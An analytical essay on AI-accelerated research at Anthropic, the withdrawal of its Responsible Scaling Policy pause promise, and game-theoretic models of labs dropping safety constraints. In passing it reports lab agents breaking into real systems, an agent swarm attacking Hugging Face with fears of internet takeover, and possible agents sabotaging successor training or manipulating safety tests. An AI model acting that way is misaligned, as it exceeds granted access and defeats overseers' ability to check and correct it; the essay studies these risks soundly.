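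Outsiders can't check METR's 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to the summary of METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether redacted material had mattered to those conclusions. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Releasing the evidence might therefore not settle the question, but other researchers could at least see how much the figure depends on METR's judgement.

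Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many days researchers save with each new model, because competitors could not copy a total.

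Another objection comes from an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI. It points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's agents also use inference compute to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and frontier labs have increased inference compute enormously since the earlier period. Part of what METR attributes to AI could therefore come from running many more agents, which investors and customers pay for.

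If this is right, the wait slows research even less, because Anthropic can run as many copies of the older model during the wait. If half of AI's contribution came from extra copies, the slowdown estimated above would fall from nearly 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. The author's employer competes with Anthropic, but the objection is good and the published evidence does not refute it.

METR gives reasons the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its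 Haiku 5.5 model. METR's result was also higher than many specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether the lost time compounds

A slowdown of 2 or 3 per cent matters much more if progress comes mainly from the loop itself than if it depends on outside compute. If all growth comes from the loop, a 3 per cent slowdown puts the lab 11 days behind after one year and 55 days behind after five. If progress depends on outside compute that grows fivefold a year, the same slowdown leaves the lab about seven days behind, and the gap stops growing.

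In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimated that the loop was well below the threshold at which it would sustain itself. To reach that threshold, research productivity would have to rise fourfold over a ten-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their estimate implies a rise of only about 2.4-fold.

METR's study is good evidence that the feedback has become stronger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR measured how fast capability scores rise, while Cunningham's threshold concerns research productivity, and the two differ if each further point takes more research than the last. Progress can also double in a loop below the threshold. When researchers first get agents good enough to use every day, their work speeds up, but the acceleration then fades unless later models bring equally large gains or outside inputs keep growing,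 so one year of faster progress is consistent with a loop either above or below the threshold.

METR's interviews suggest that AI mostly assists people at Anthropic and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon become more important. It found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, which would favour continued acceleration. But it has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

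Anthropic gave investors a similar warning a few days before METR published its study, when it amended its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Hyperdimensional quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently" meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Based on the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

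A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose possible risks early, and it may also benefit from appearing to pull ahead. The filing is still useful evidence that Anthropic expected its internal use of AI to speed up development considerably. However, a company can meet a definition of dramatic acceleration through a one-time increase in speed, so meeting it wouldn't show that the gains compound.

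The Hyperdimensional essay finds ample evidence of what it calls weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into making better versions of itself, as iron tools were for making iron. It finds almost none of strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. The distinction matters for human control, but it does not determine whether the cost of a wait compounds. Progress can compound in a loop that still needs people if each better model raises their output enough, and it can slow down in a fully automated loop if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

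Stronger feedback would also make the wait a larger share of each cycle. Suppose the first cycle takes 90 days, each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and each wait still sets the lab back 2.8 days. By the tenth cycle, the work takes 35 days and the slowdown has risen from 3 to 7 per cent. After about 20 months, the lab is 28 days behind, compared with 19 if the slowdown had stayed at 3 per cent.

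In a much faster loop, a new model might be able to build its successor in seven days while the older model needed 14. The 14-day wait would then double the length of every cycle. It would also mean that a new model could help build a better one at most about 26 times a year, compared with six times with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Amodei wants a speed limit for this situation, in which a lab that kept the 14-day wait would progress at half the speed of a similar competitor without one. Today, it would be only a few per cent slower.

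## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait voluntarily and can drop it at any time. In February 2026 it had already withdrawn a much larger commitment, its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Developers rarely abandon a safety constraint publicly and explain why, so this case is useful evidence of how much a constraint's cost affects whether a company keeps it.

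### What Anthropic had promised

The promise was part of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level requires stricter security and testing than the one below. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

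Anthropic left itself almost no room to relax these rules in response to a competitor. It could loosen them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote said that Anthropic could also lower a model's safety level if the world's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

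By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The policy's main rule still required Anthropic to pause pretraining if a new model became as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 security standard and that standard was not yet in place.

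Two thresholds in the 2025 policy concerned the self-improvement loop. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop governments from stealing the model. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 security would involve.

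### The conditions for delay since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations, which are set out in an appendix.

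One is a clear lead. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. There must also be "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

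In the other case, Anthropic's competitors are careful. If there is "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and one rival both have highly capable models, and the rival's safeguards are weak. Because Anthropic has no lead and not all its competitors are careful, it no longer has to pause. But it must explain in a published Risk Report how the comparison with rivals affected its decision. If the comparison was a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governance, must approve the report.

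Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) still included the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, in July.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had written its own exception into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

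| Policy | Competitor behaviour that changes the rule | Default if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Recklessness that threatens imminent catastrophe | Keep the requirement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Keep the requirement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passing, or nearing, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Keep the requirement |
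| Anthropic, February 2026 | Being far behind, or having strong safeguards | No required delay |

The biggest difference is in the last column. OpenAI's clause and the older Anthropic policies keep a requirement in force until there is evidence that a rival is behaving dangerously. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if there is evidence about rivals. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it will use its best judgement. Because labs keep much of their work secret, what a policy requires when evidence is missing could matter more often than its conditions.

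### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests often can't show whether a model has passed a danger threshold. For example, its models do well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they are dangerous, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases, but uncertain results were weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might find it very hard or even impossible to put the safeguards for the higher levels in place.

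Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. Anthropic says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). The change came during a dispute with the US Department of Defense that put a $200 million contract at risk, but an unnamed source said the timing was unrelated. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives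 of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

### The part that cost played

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published an estimate of what a pause would cost. The closest figure is in Anthropic's 2025 policy, where it expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Some of those people would have worked in security anyway, so the constraint added less than that. Anthropic later said that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no amount. OpenAI gave no estimate with its adjustment clause either, and published its 20 per cent monitoring overhead only 16 months later.

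Three explanations fit at least some of this record: the cost of pausing was too high, the cost was unknown and open-ended, or a pause would have improved safety little while rivals continued their work.

The explanation with the least direct evidence is that the cost was simply too high. By Anthropic's own account, the cost of the only part of the promise it had to carry out was not too high. However, one clause in version 3.0 suggests that the company was reluctant to promise a delay regardless of the cost. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but does not promise to delay in the meantime. Such a safeguard would be feasible and a rival would already be using it, so neither impossibility nor unfair competition could explain the reluctance.

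The case for an unknown and open-ended cost is much stronger, because a pause that lasts until someone solves an open problem has no known end. When Anthropic announced the first policy in 2023, it warned that the ASL-4 measures might depend on "unsolved research problems", such as showing from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Two and a half years later, those measures were still largely undefined. To show the scale of the problem, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

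A pause is more expensive to prepare for when its length is unknown. A lab might have a one-in-six chance each month of finishing the work that would let it resume training. The pause would then last six months on average, but the lab would need 17 months' money to be 95 per cent sure of outlasting it. If it knew the pause would last exactly six months, it would need only six months' money. Anthropic promised in 2023 to plan its finances for a pause, but it could hardly do so without some idea of how long the pause would last.

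The timing also fits this explanation. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. Passing that threshold would not have forced a long pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards, but the next threshold required a security standard that did not yet exist. The promise had restricted little while the models were far from that next threshold, but its shadow price was about to rise.

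Anthropic's statements mostly support the remaining explanation, that a pause would have improved safety very little. The company argues in version 3.0 that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument's strength depends on the danger. It is strong for misuse, because someone who wants help making a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is weaker for accidents that a lab's own agents cause while helping to build its next model. Suppose five labs each run an independent 2 per cent risk of such an accident causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 per cent. If one lab pauses, the total falls to 7.8 per cent, which removes nearly all of the risk that lab was adding. The pause would make the world less safe only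 if it raised the risk at each of the other four labs above about 2.5 per cent. That could happen if they relied heavily on the first lab's safety research, but Anthropic would need to show that they do.

If weak benefits had been the only problem, then, Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for dangers inside its own loop, such as an agent that sabotages the training of its successor. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for preventing sabotage but says it can't guarantee this, because future systems may be able to detect and manipulate its tests. The reason is that nobody knows what meeting the standard will take, which has nothing to do with competitors.

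The conditions for delay don't show how much Anthropic was swayed by what it stood to lose from a pause, compared with how little a pause would help, because competition affects both. When a rival is close behind, a lab has more to lose from pausing and the world has less to gain. The most plausible reading is that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it could not tell how long a pause would last and doubted that a pause would help. For dangers inside the loop, the uncertain length probably mattered more.

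### The critics and the replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepts that Anthropic may have had good reasons to change course, but he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that this makes it harder for labs and governments to trust and coordinate with one another. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it faced a decision about a particular model.

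*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the change, defends it. The essay says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the essay replies that the policy clearly presented itself as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said directly that the promise depended on other companies if it had meant that.

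The critics are right about the 2023 text. Its emergency exception was for far worse behaviour than a competitor's weak safeguards, and its footnote said that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse Anthropic's. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies, describes the RSP as something "we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. The defence is stronger for the 2025 version, whose footnote on rivals gave readers fair warning.

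A company that drops a safety constraint avoids delay but loses trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first policy, and how laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic can fairly claim that the policy achieved a good deal. But a company that withdraws a promise shortly before it would have become burdensome gives competitors less reason to rely on its next one, and any agreement to slow down together depends on companies relying on each other's promises.

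### The record since the change

Within six months of Anthropic's change, both companies had paused some of their training after their agents broke into real systems, although no binding pledge required them to. The pauses show that a company can accept a constraint that slows its work without having promised to, but they are weaker evidence of what a company will do when nothing has gone wrong.

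Meanwhile, people in the industry had begun to ask for a slowdown that applied to everyone. In July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for coordinated pacing. In September, Amodei took up the phrase in his essay and proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company
- common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries
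- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on its own. That step lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its commitments, but does not slow research much. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A coordinated slowdown would avoid both of Kaplan's objections, since no competitor would be "blazing ahead".

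Amodei's essay adds that a pause might do little for safety if it comes too early. He thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now, so researchers could not have done much with the extra time. He thinks today's models offer an almost endless supply of evidence about those problems. If he is right, a pause was more valuable in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, than in 2023.

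He said he changed his mind about the pace of AI because of the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the labs' agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

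In November, Anthropic went further than its September commitment. Besides the 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next model, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic slowed down alone, without a new incident forcing it to, nine months after Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors advanced.

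These cases suggest that companies may be more likely to keep a safety constraint after an incident, or when they can predict how much time it will take. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after security failures without knowing how long the repairs would take. When no single incident compelled it to act, Anthropic chose measures with stated lengths of 14 days for each model and at least six weeks for the next training run. But the sample is small, and the November measures followed a summer of alarming incidents, so they don't show what Anthropic would have done in a year without them.

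None of these measures held Anthropic back as much as the old promise might have. By November, Anthropic thought it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. If it had judged under the 2025 policy that it had reached that point, it would have needed ASL-4 security. Without that security, it would probably have had to stop training until the security was in place. The current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or all its rivals are careful.

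Even the old promise would not have been enough for some critics. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects a pause but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under the 2023 promise, failing to meet a written standard would have triggered a pause, whereas the trigger is now what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't check.

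A better test may come in January 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether to extend the six-week delay. If it extended the delay without a new incident and while competitors were still training, it would be voluntarily accepting an open-ended disadvantage, which neither company clearly did in 2026.

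## Economic models of who pays and who keeps the constraint

If Anthropic extends its delay while its rivals keep training, it gives up some of its chance of leading the market to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which also benefits its rivals. Economists analyse such choices with game theory, which models decisions whose results depend on what others do. A game with two developers can show why both might drop a constraint even though each would prefer that both keep it.

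### A game with two developers

Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each could drop the same safety constraint. If both keep it or both drop it, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one drops it, that lab's chance rises to 70 per cent. Each lab that drops it adds an independent 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing. These numbers are invented. A lab's expected payoff is

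100 × chance of winning × chance of no catastrophe.

| | Rival keeps the constraint | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the constraint | 50 | 25.5 |
| Lab drops it | 59.5 | 36.1 |

Each lab gets more by dropping the constraint, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and get 36.1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have got 50 if both had kept the constraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses the same structure to argue that competitors will reduce alignment to the minimum, but that conclusion depends on the payoffs.

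If dropping the constraint alone raised a lab's chance of winning only to 55 per cent, the lab would get 46.8 by doing so, less than the 50 it would get if both labs kept the constraint. It would also do better to keep the constraint if its rival dropped it, so both labs would keep it without any agreement. If the chance of winning were between about 57.5 and 58.8 per cent, the labs could settle into either both keeping the constraint or both dropping it, and each would do whatever it expected the other to do.

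To express these limits as time, we need to know how much a head start matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. At that rate, the two labs would keep a constraint that set them back by up to about four months. If dropping it added only a 1 per cent risk, they would drop any constraint that set them back by more than about eight days, even though both would be worse off. So competing labs will reliably keep a constraint that causes a short delay only if they believe it prevents a substantial risk. The rate of 1.08 is uncertain, because Gan chose it to make the labs in the model put half their compute into research.

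A longer lead changes the leader's choice more than the follower's. Suppose one lab has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both keep the constraint, and dropping it raises a lab's odds by the same factor as in the table. The leader now does better by keeping the constraint, because it has little left to win and much to lose. The follower still does better by dropping it, which raises its own payoff from 10 to 17.5 but cuts the leader's from 90 to 67.5. The leader loses more than the follower gains, so it could pay the follower to keep the constraint and still be better off. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a similar result by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader shares some of its technology with a rival that agrees to leave the race.

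Two equal labs need more than a promise to keep the constraint, because each gains 9.5 by breaking it. Suppose they inspect each other, and a lab that catches its rival cheating drops the constraint too, quickly enough to cancel the rival's advantage. A lab that cheats then gets 36.1 if caught and 59.5 if not, so cheating lowers its expected payoff once the chance of detection exceeds 41 per cent. The agreement is worth 13.9 to each lab, which is the most either would spend on inspections.

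Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar test to a pause agreed between two countries. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would catch up with the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond and making more monitoring necessary. In Gan's example, the agreement can last until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start.

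### Leads, rivals and cheaper safety

An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), lets each team choose any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. All the teams in a race have the same "enmity", which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

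If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If the leader wins, the second team's expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Halving the lead would halve the leader's safety level.

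Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and maximum enmity, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 per cent if everyone knows. Adding more teams raises the probability in both cases.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Their two firms can change speed at any time, and a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide when to skimp on safety but not to respond to a rival. AI developers release new models every few months and react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic.

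In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is stable and pacing is not when the risk is low, and the reverse is true when it is high. At risks in between, either can be stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern, in which a company that always develops unsafely risks losing everything it would have won. If each company must choose one approach for the whole game, both develop unsafely when that risk is below about 52 per cent and safely when it is above 92 per cent. Between those levels, either outcome can be stable.

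Jensen and colleagues treat the safety tax as a measure of how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A lab divides its compute between safety and performance, and

odds of avoiding disaster ∝ (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ, with performance ∝ (performance compute)^β.

A high θ means a high safety tax. Suppose α and β are both one half, and compute becomes cheaper, so the lab uses four times as much for each purpose. The odds of avoiding disaster then rise by 41 per cent if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29 per cent if θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute can therefore make a race more dangerous even if labs use the same share of it for safety. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, but that a small subsidy can make disaster more likely.

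Making safety easier to achieve may also help less than expected. Safety breakthroughs may not always lead to safer systems, because a company can respond by taking more risks to improve performance (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*). *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls this risk compensation and predicts more of it from companies still far from the best performance they could achieve.

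Gan's race model shows the same effect. Three competing labs each put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule raises the safety share to 25 per cent, the labs raise their research share to 75 per cent and leave no compute for customers. The risk still falls, but only to 54 per cent. A shared limit on research speed reduces the risk to 6 per cent, though the labs then take 69 months to complete a stage of development that would otherwise take 18.

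When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common limit. This supports one of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, which was that stopping alone would do little for safety. It gives less support to replacing limits on speed with voluntary audits. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits, but in Gan's model it does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speed.

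### How the required safety spending changes with capability

These models mostly represent the safety tax as one fixed number. A safety tax function instead gives the safety spending needed at each capability level, as a share of capability spending.

The shape of the function depends on the problem. Once builders have found a suitable fire-resistant material, they can keep using it to prevent many fires at little extra expense. Computer security requires continual spending because each new technology brings new weaknesses. AI safety could combine the two, with a large effort at some stage and a smaller permanent one afterwards. The function would then rise to a peak and fall to a lower, steady level.

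Here is an invented example with five stages, each of which takes two months of capability work.

| Stage | Safety tax | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2 months |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 months |
| 3 | 100% | 2 months |
| 4 | 60% | 1.2 months |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 months |

A lab that measured the tax at stage 1 and assumed it would stay constant would plan for a total delay of one month, but the delay would be four months. The average tax of 40 per cent is also misleading, because a lab that could tolerate no more than 40 per cent at any stage would fail at stages 3 and 4.

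A lab with a four-month lead could complete all five stages safely without being overtaken, as long as it had two months of lead left for the peak at stage 3. If it waited an extra two months at stage 1 and learned nothing that helped later, it would reach stage 3 with only 1.4 months left. Competitive pressure to drop the constraint would be strongest then, and dropping it would probably be most dangerous.

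If the peak comes only once AI is somewhat more capable than people, the overheads that developers measured in 2026 are a poor guide to it. Nobody knows the true function, which also depends on how much risk society will accept. A stricter safety target may require only a little more spending when the problem is well understood, but the range of plausible requirements is wide when it isn't, and a developer may learn where the peak was only after passing it.

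### Customers or capability research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where the compute for extra safety research should come from. In his model, a regulator divides one lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with initial shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the probability that people lose control of AI is 75 per cent.

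The regulator tries to minimise that probability within two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Safety knowledge reduces all later risk, and it builds up at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Half of the original learning therefore continues without any dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns to compute. If the regulator takes the extra compute from customers and keeps the shares constant, it can raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent, which makes learning 36 per cent faster. The customers' share falls to 35.2 per cent. The value of their services is also proportional to the square root of their share, so they lose 1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45), or 11.5 per cent, of that value. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to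 58 per cent.

Spending more of the safety compute early reduces the probability further, to 51 per cent. Under this schedule, safety gets over a third of the compute at the start and its original 5 per cent in the second half of capability development. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has less compute and its models are weaker. If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent. In both cases, the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk rate added up over the period) falls by about half.

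In this plan, capability research keeps its 50 per cent, so the extra safety work causes no lag. But Gan assumes that the lab's total compute grows at the same rate however well it serves its customers. A real lab that served its customers less well might earn less and buy fewer chips, which would delay its research.

Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives safety research more time, so moving a small amount of compute from capability research to safety research reduces hazard 25 per cent more than moving the same amount from customers. But customers then wait longer for the best models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished.

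How much the second wait matters depends on whether customers could use that compute. If they could use all of it, they would end up with 95 per cent of the lab's compute, and research funding would remove 0.062 units of hazard per unit of lost service. Customer funding removes 0.084, so the funding should come from customers. If customers could never use more than their original 45 per cent, research funding removes 0.111, and the funding should come from research as well. The two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5 per cent of the lab's compute, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

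This threshold rises if the regulator asks customers to give up more, because each further cut hurts them more than the last. It also depends heavily on the value assigned to customer services. If their value grows with the fourth root of the quantity supplied instead of the square root, the threshold rises to 240 per cent, so research should bear the cut regardless of how much customers could use.

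The result also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research uses more than 64 per cent, the compute for safety work should again come from research in every case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that the company should support more safety work by slowing capability research. That is plausible, but the 73 per cent also includes compute for free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent.

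Most of the inputs are judgments or assumptions.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| 18 months at full speed, with a 75% risk | Judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| A 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40% | The group's judgment about a system of outside safety assessments, which Gan treats as a pause |
| Starting compute shares of 50, 5 and 45% | Assumed |
| Compute doubles every six months | Assumed, though Anthropic's compute spending grew at this rate for a year |
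| Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development | Assumed |
| Research speed grows with the square root of compute | Assumed |
| The danger ends when the period ends | Assumed |

Gan sets the productivity of safety research using the 40 per cent figure, so that judgment accounts for much of the fall from 75 to 51 per cent. The last assumption matters even more. In a variant where danger continues after the period, dividing compute in a constant ratio, with the same limit on lost services, leaves a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe. The model is more useful for comparing ways to fund safety than for estimating how safe a lab would be.

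Gan's case for early safety work and the case for saving a lead for the peak differ on whether early knowledge still helps with later models. In Gan's baseline, it keeps its full value. Stronger models could erase the advantage of early spending by making safety research more productive, but in his model productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the period. Amodei's claim that 2023 models were too weak to reveal today's problems suggests that a large rise is possible, though he gave no figure. A lab could also do both, since it can move compute into safety research early without using up its lead.

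### The harms of delay

Gan counts the services customers lose, but delay has other effects on the public. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses many of them in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues for restraint because making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and humanity could die out if developers don't have enough of it. AI systems that do safety research can speed up the work, but they need time too. He also argues that people who oppose restraint, yet accept that some realistic futures require it, have no plan for surviving those futures.

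He also accepts that restraint delays the benefits of safe superintelligence, which include helping people alive today and protecting humanity against other dangers. If such a system would prevent half a million deaths a month, for instance, a month's delay would mean half a million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, that delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than one in 16,000. The labs in the two-developer game would drop a constraint that set them back a month unless they thought it prevented a risk of nearly 4 per cent. The public could therefore have good reason to want many constraints that competing labs would drop. This comparison assumes that the delay reduces the risk and has no other harmful effects.

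Both assumptions can fail. Slower development exposes people to already dangerous models for longer. In Gan's model, slowing capability research reduces total risk only if safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as he assumes. Below that level, the extra months of exposure add more risk than the safety research removes.

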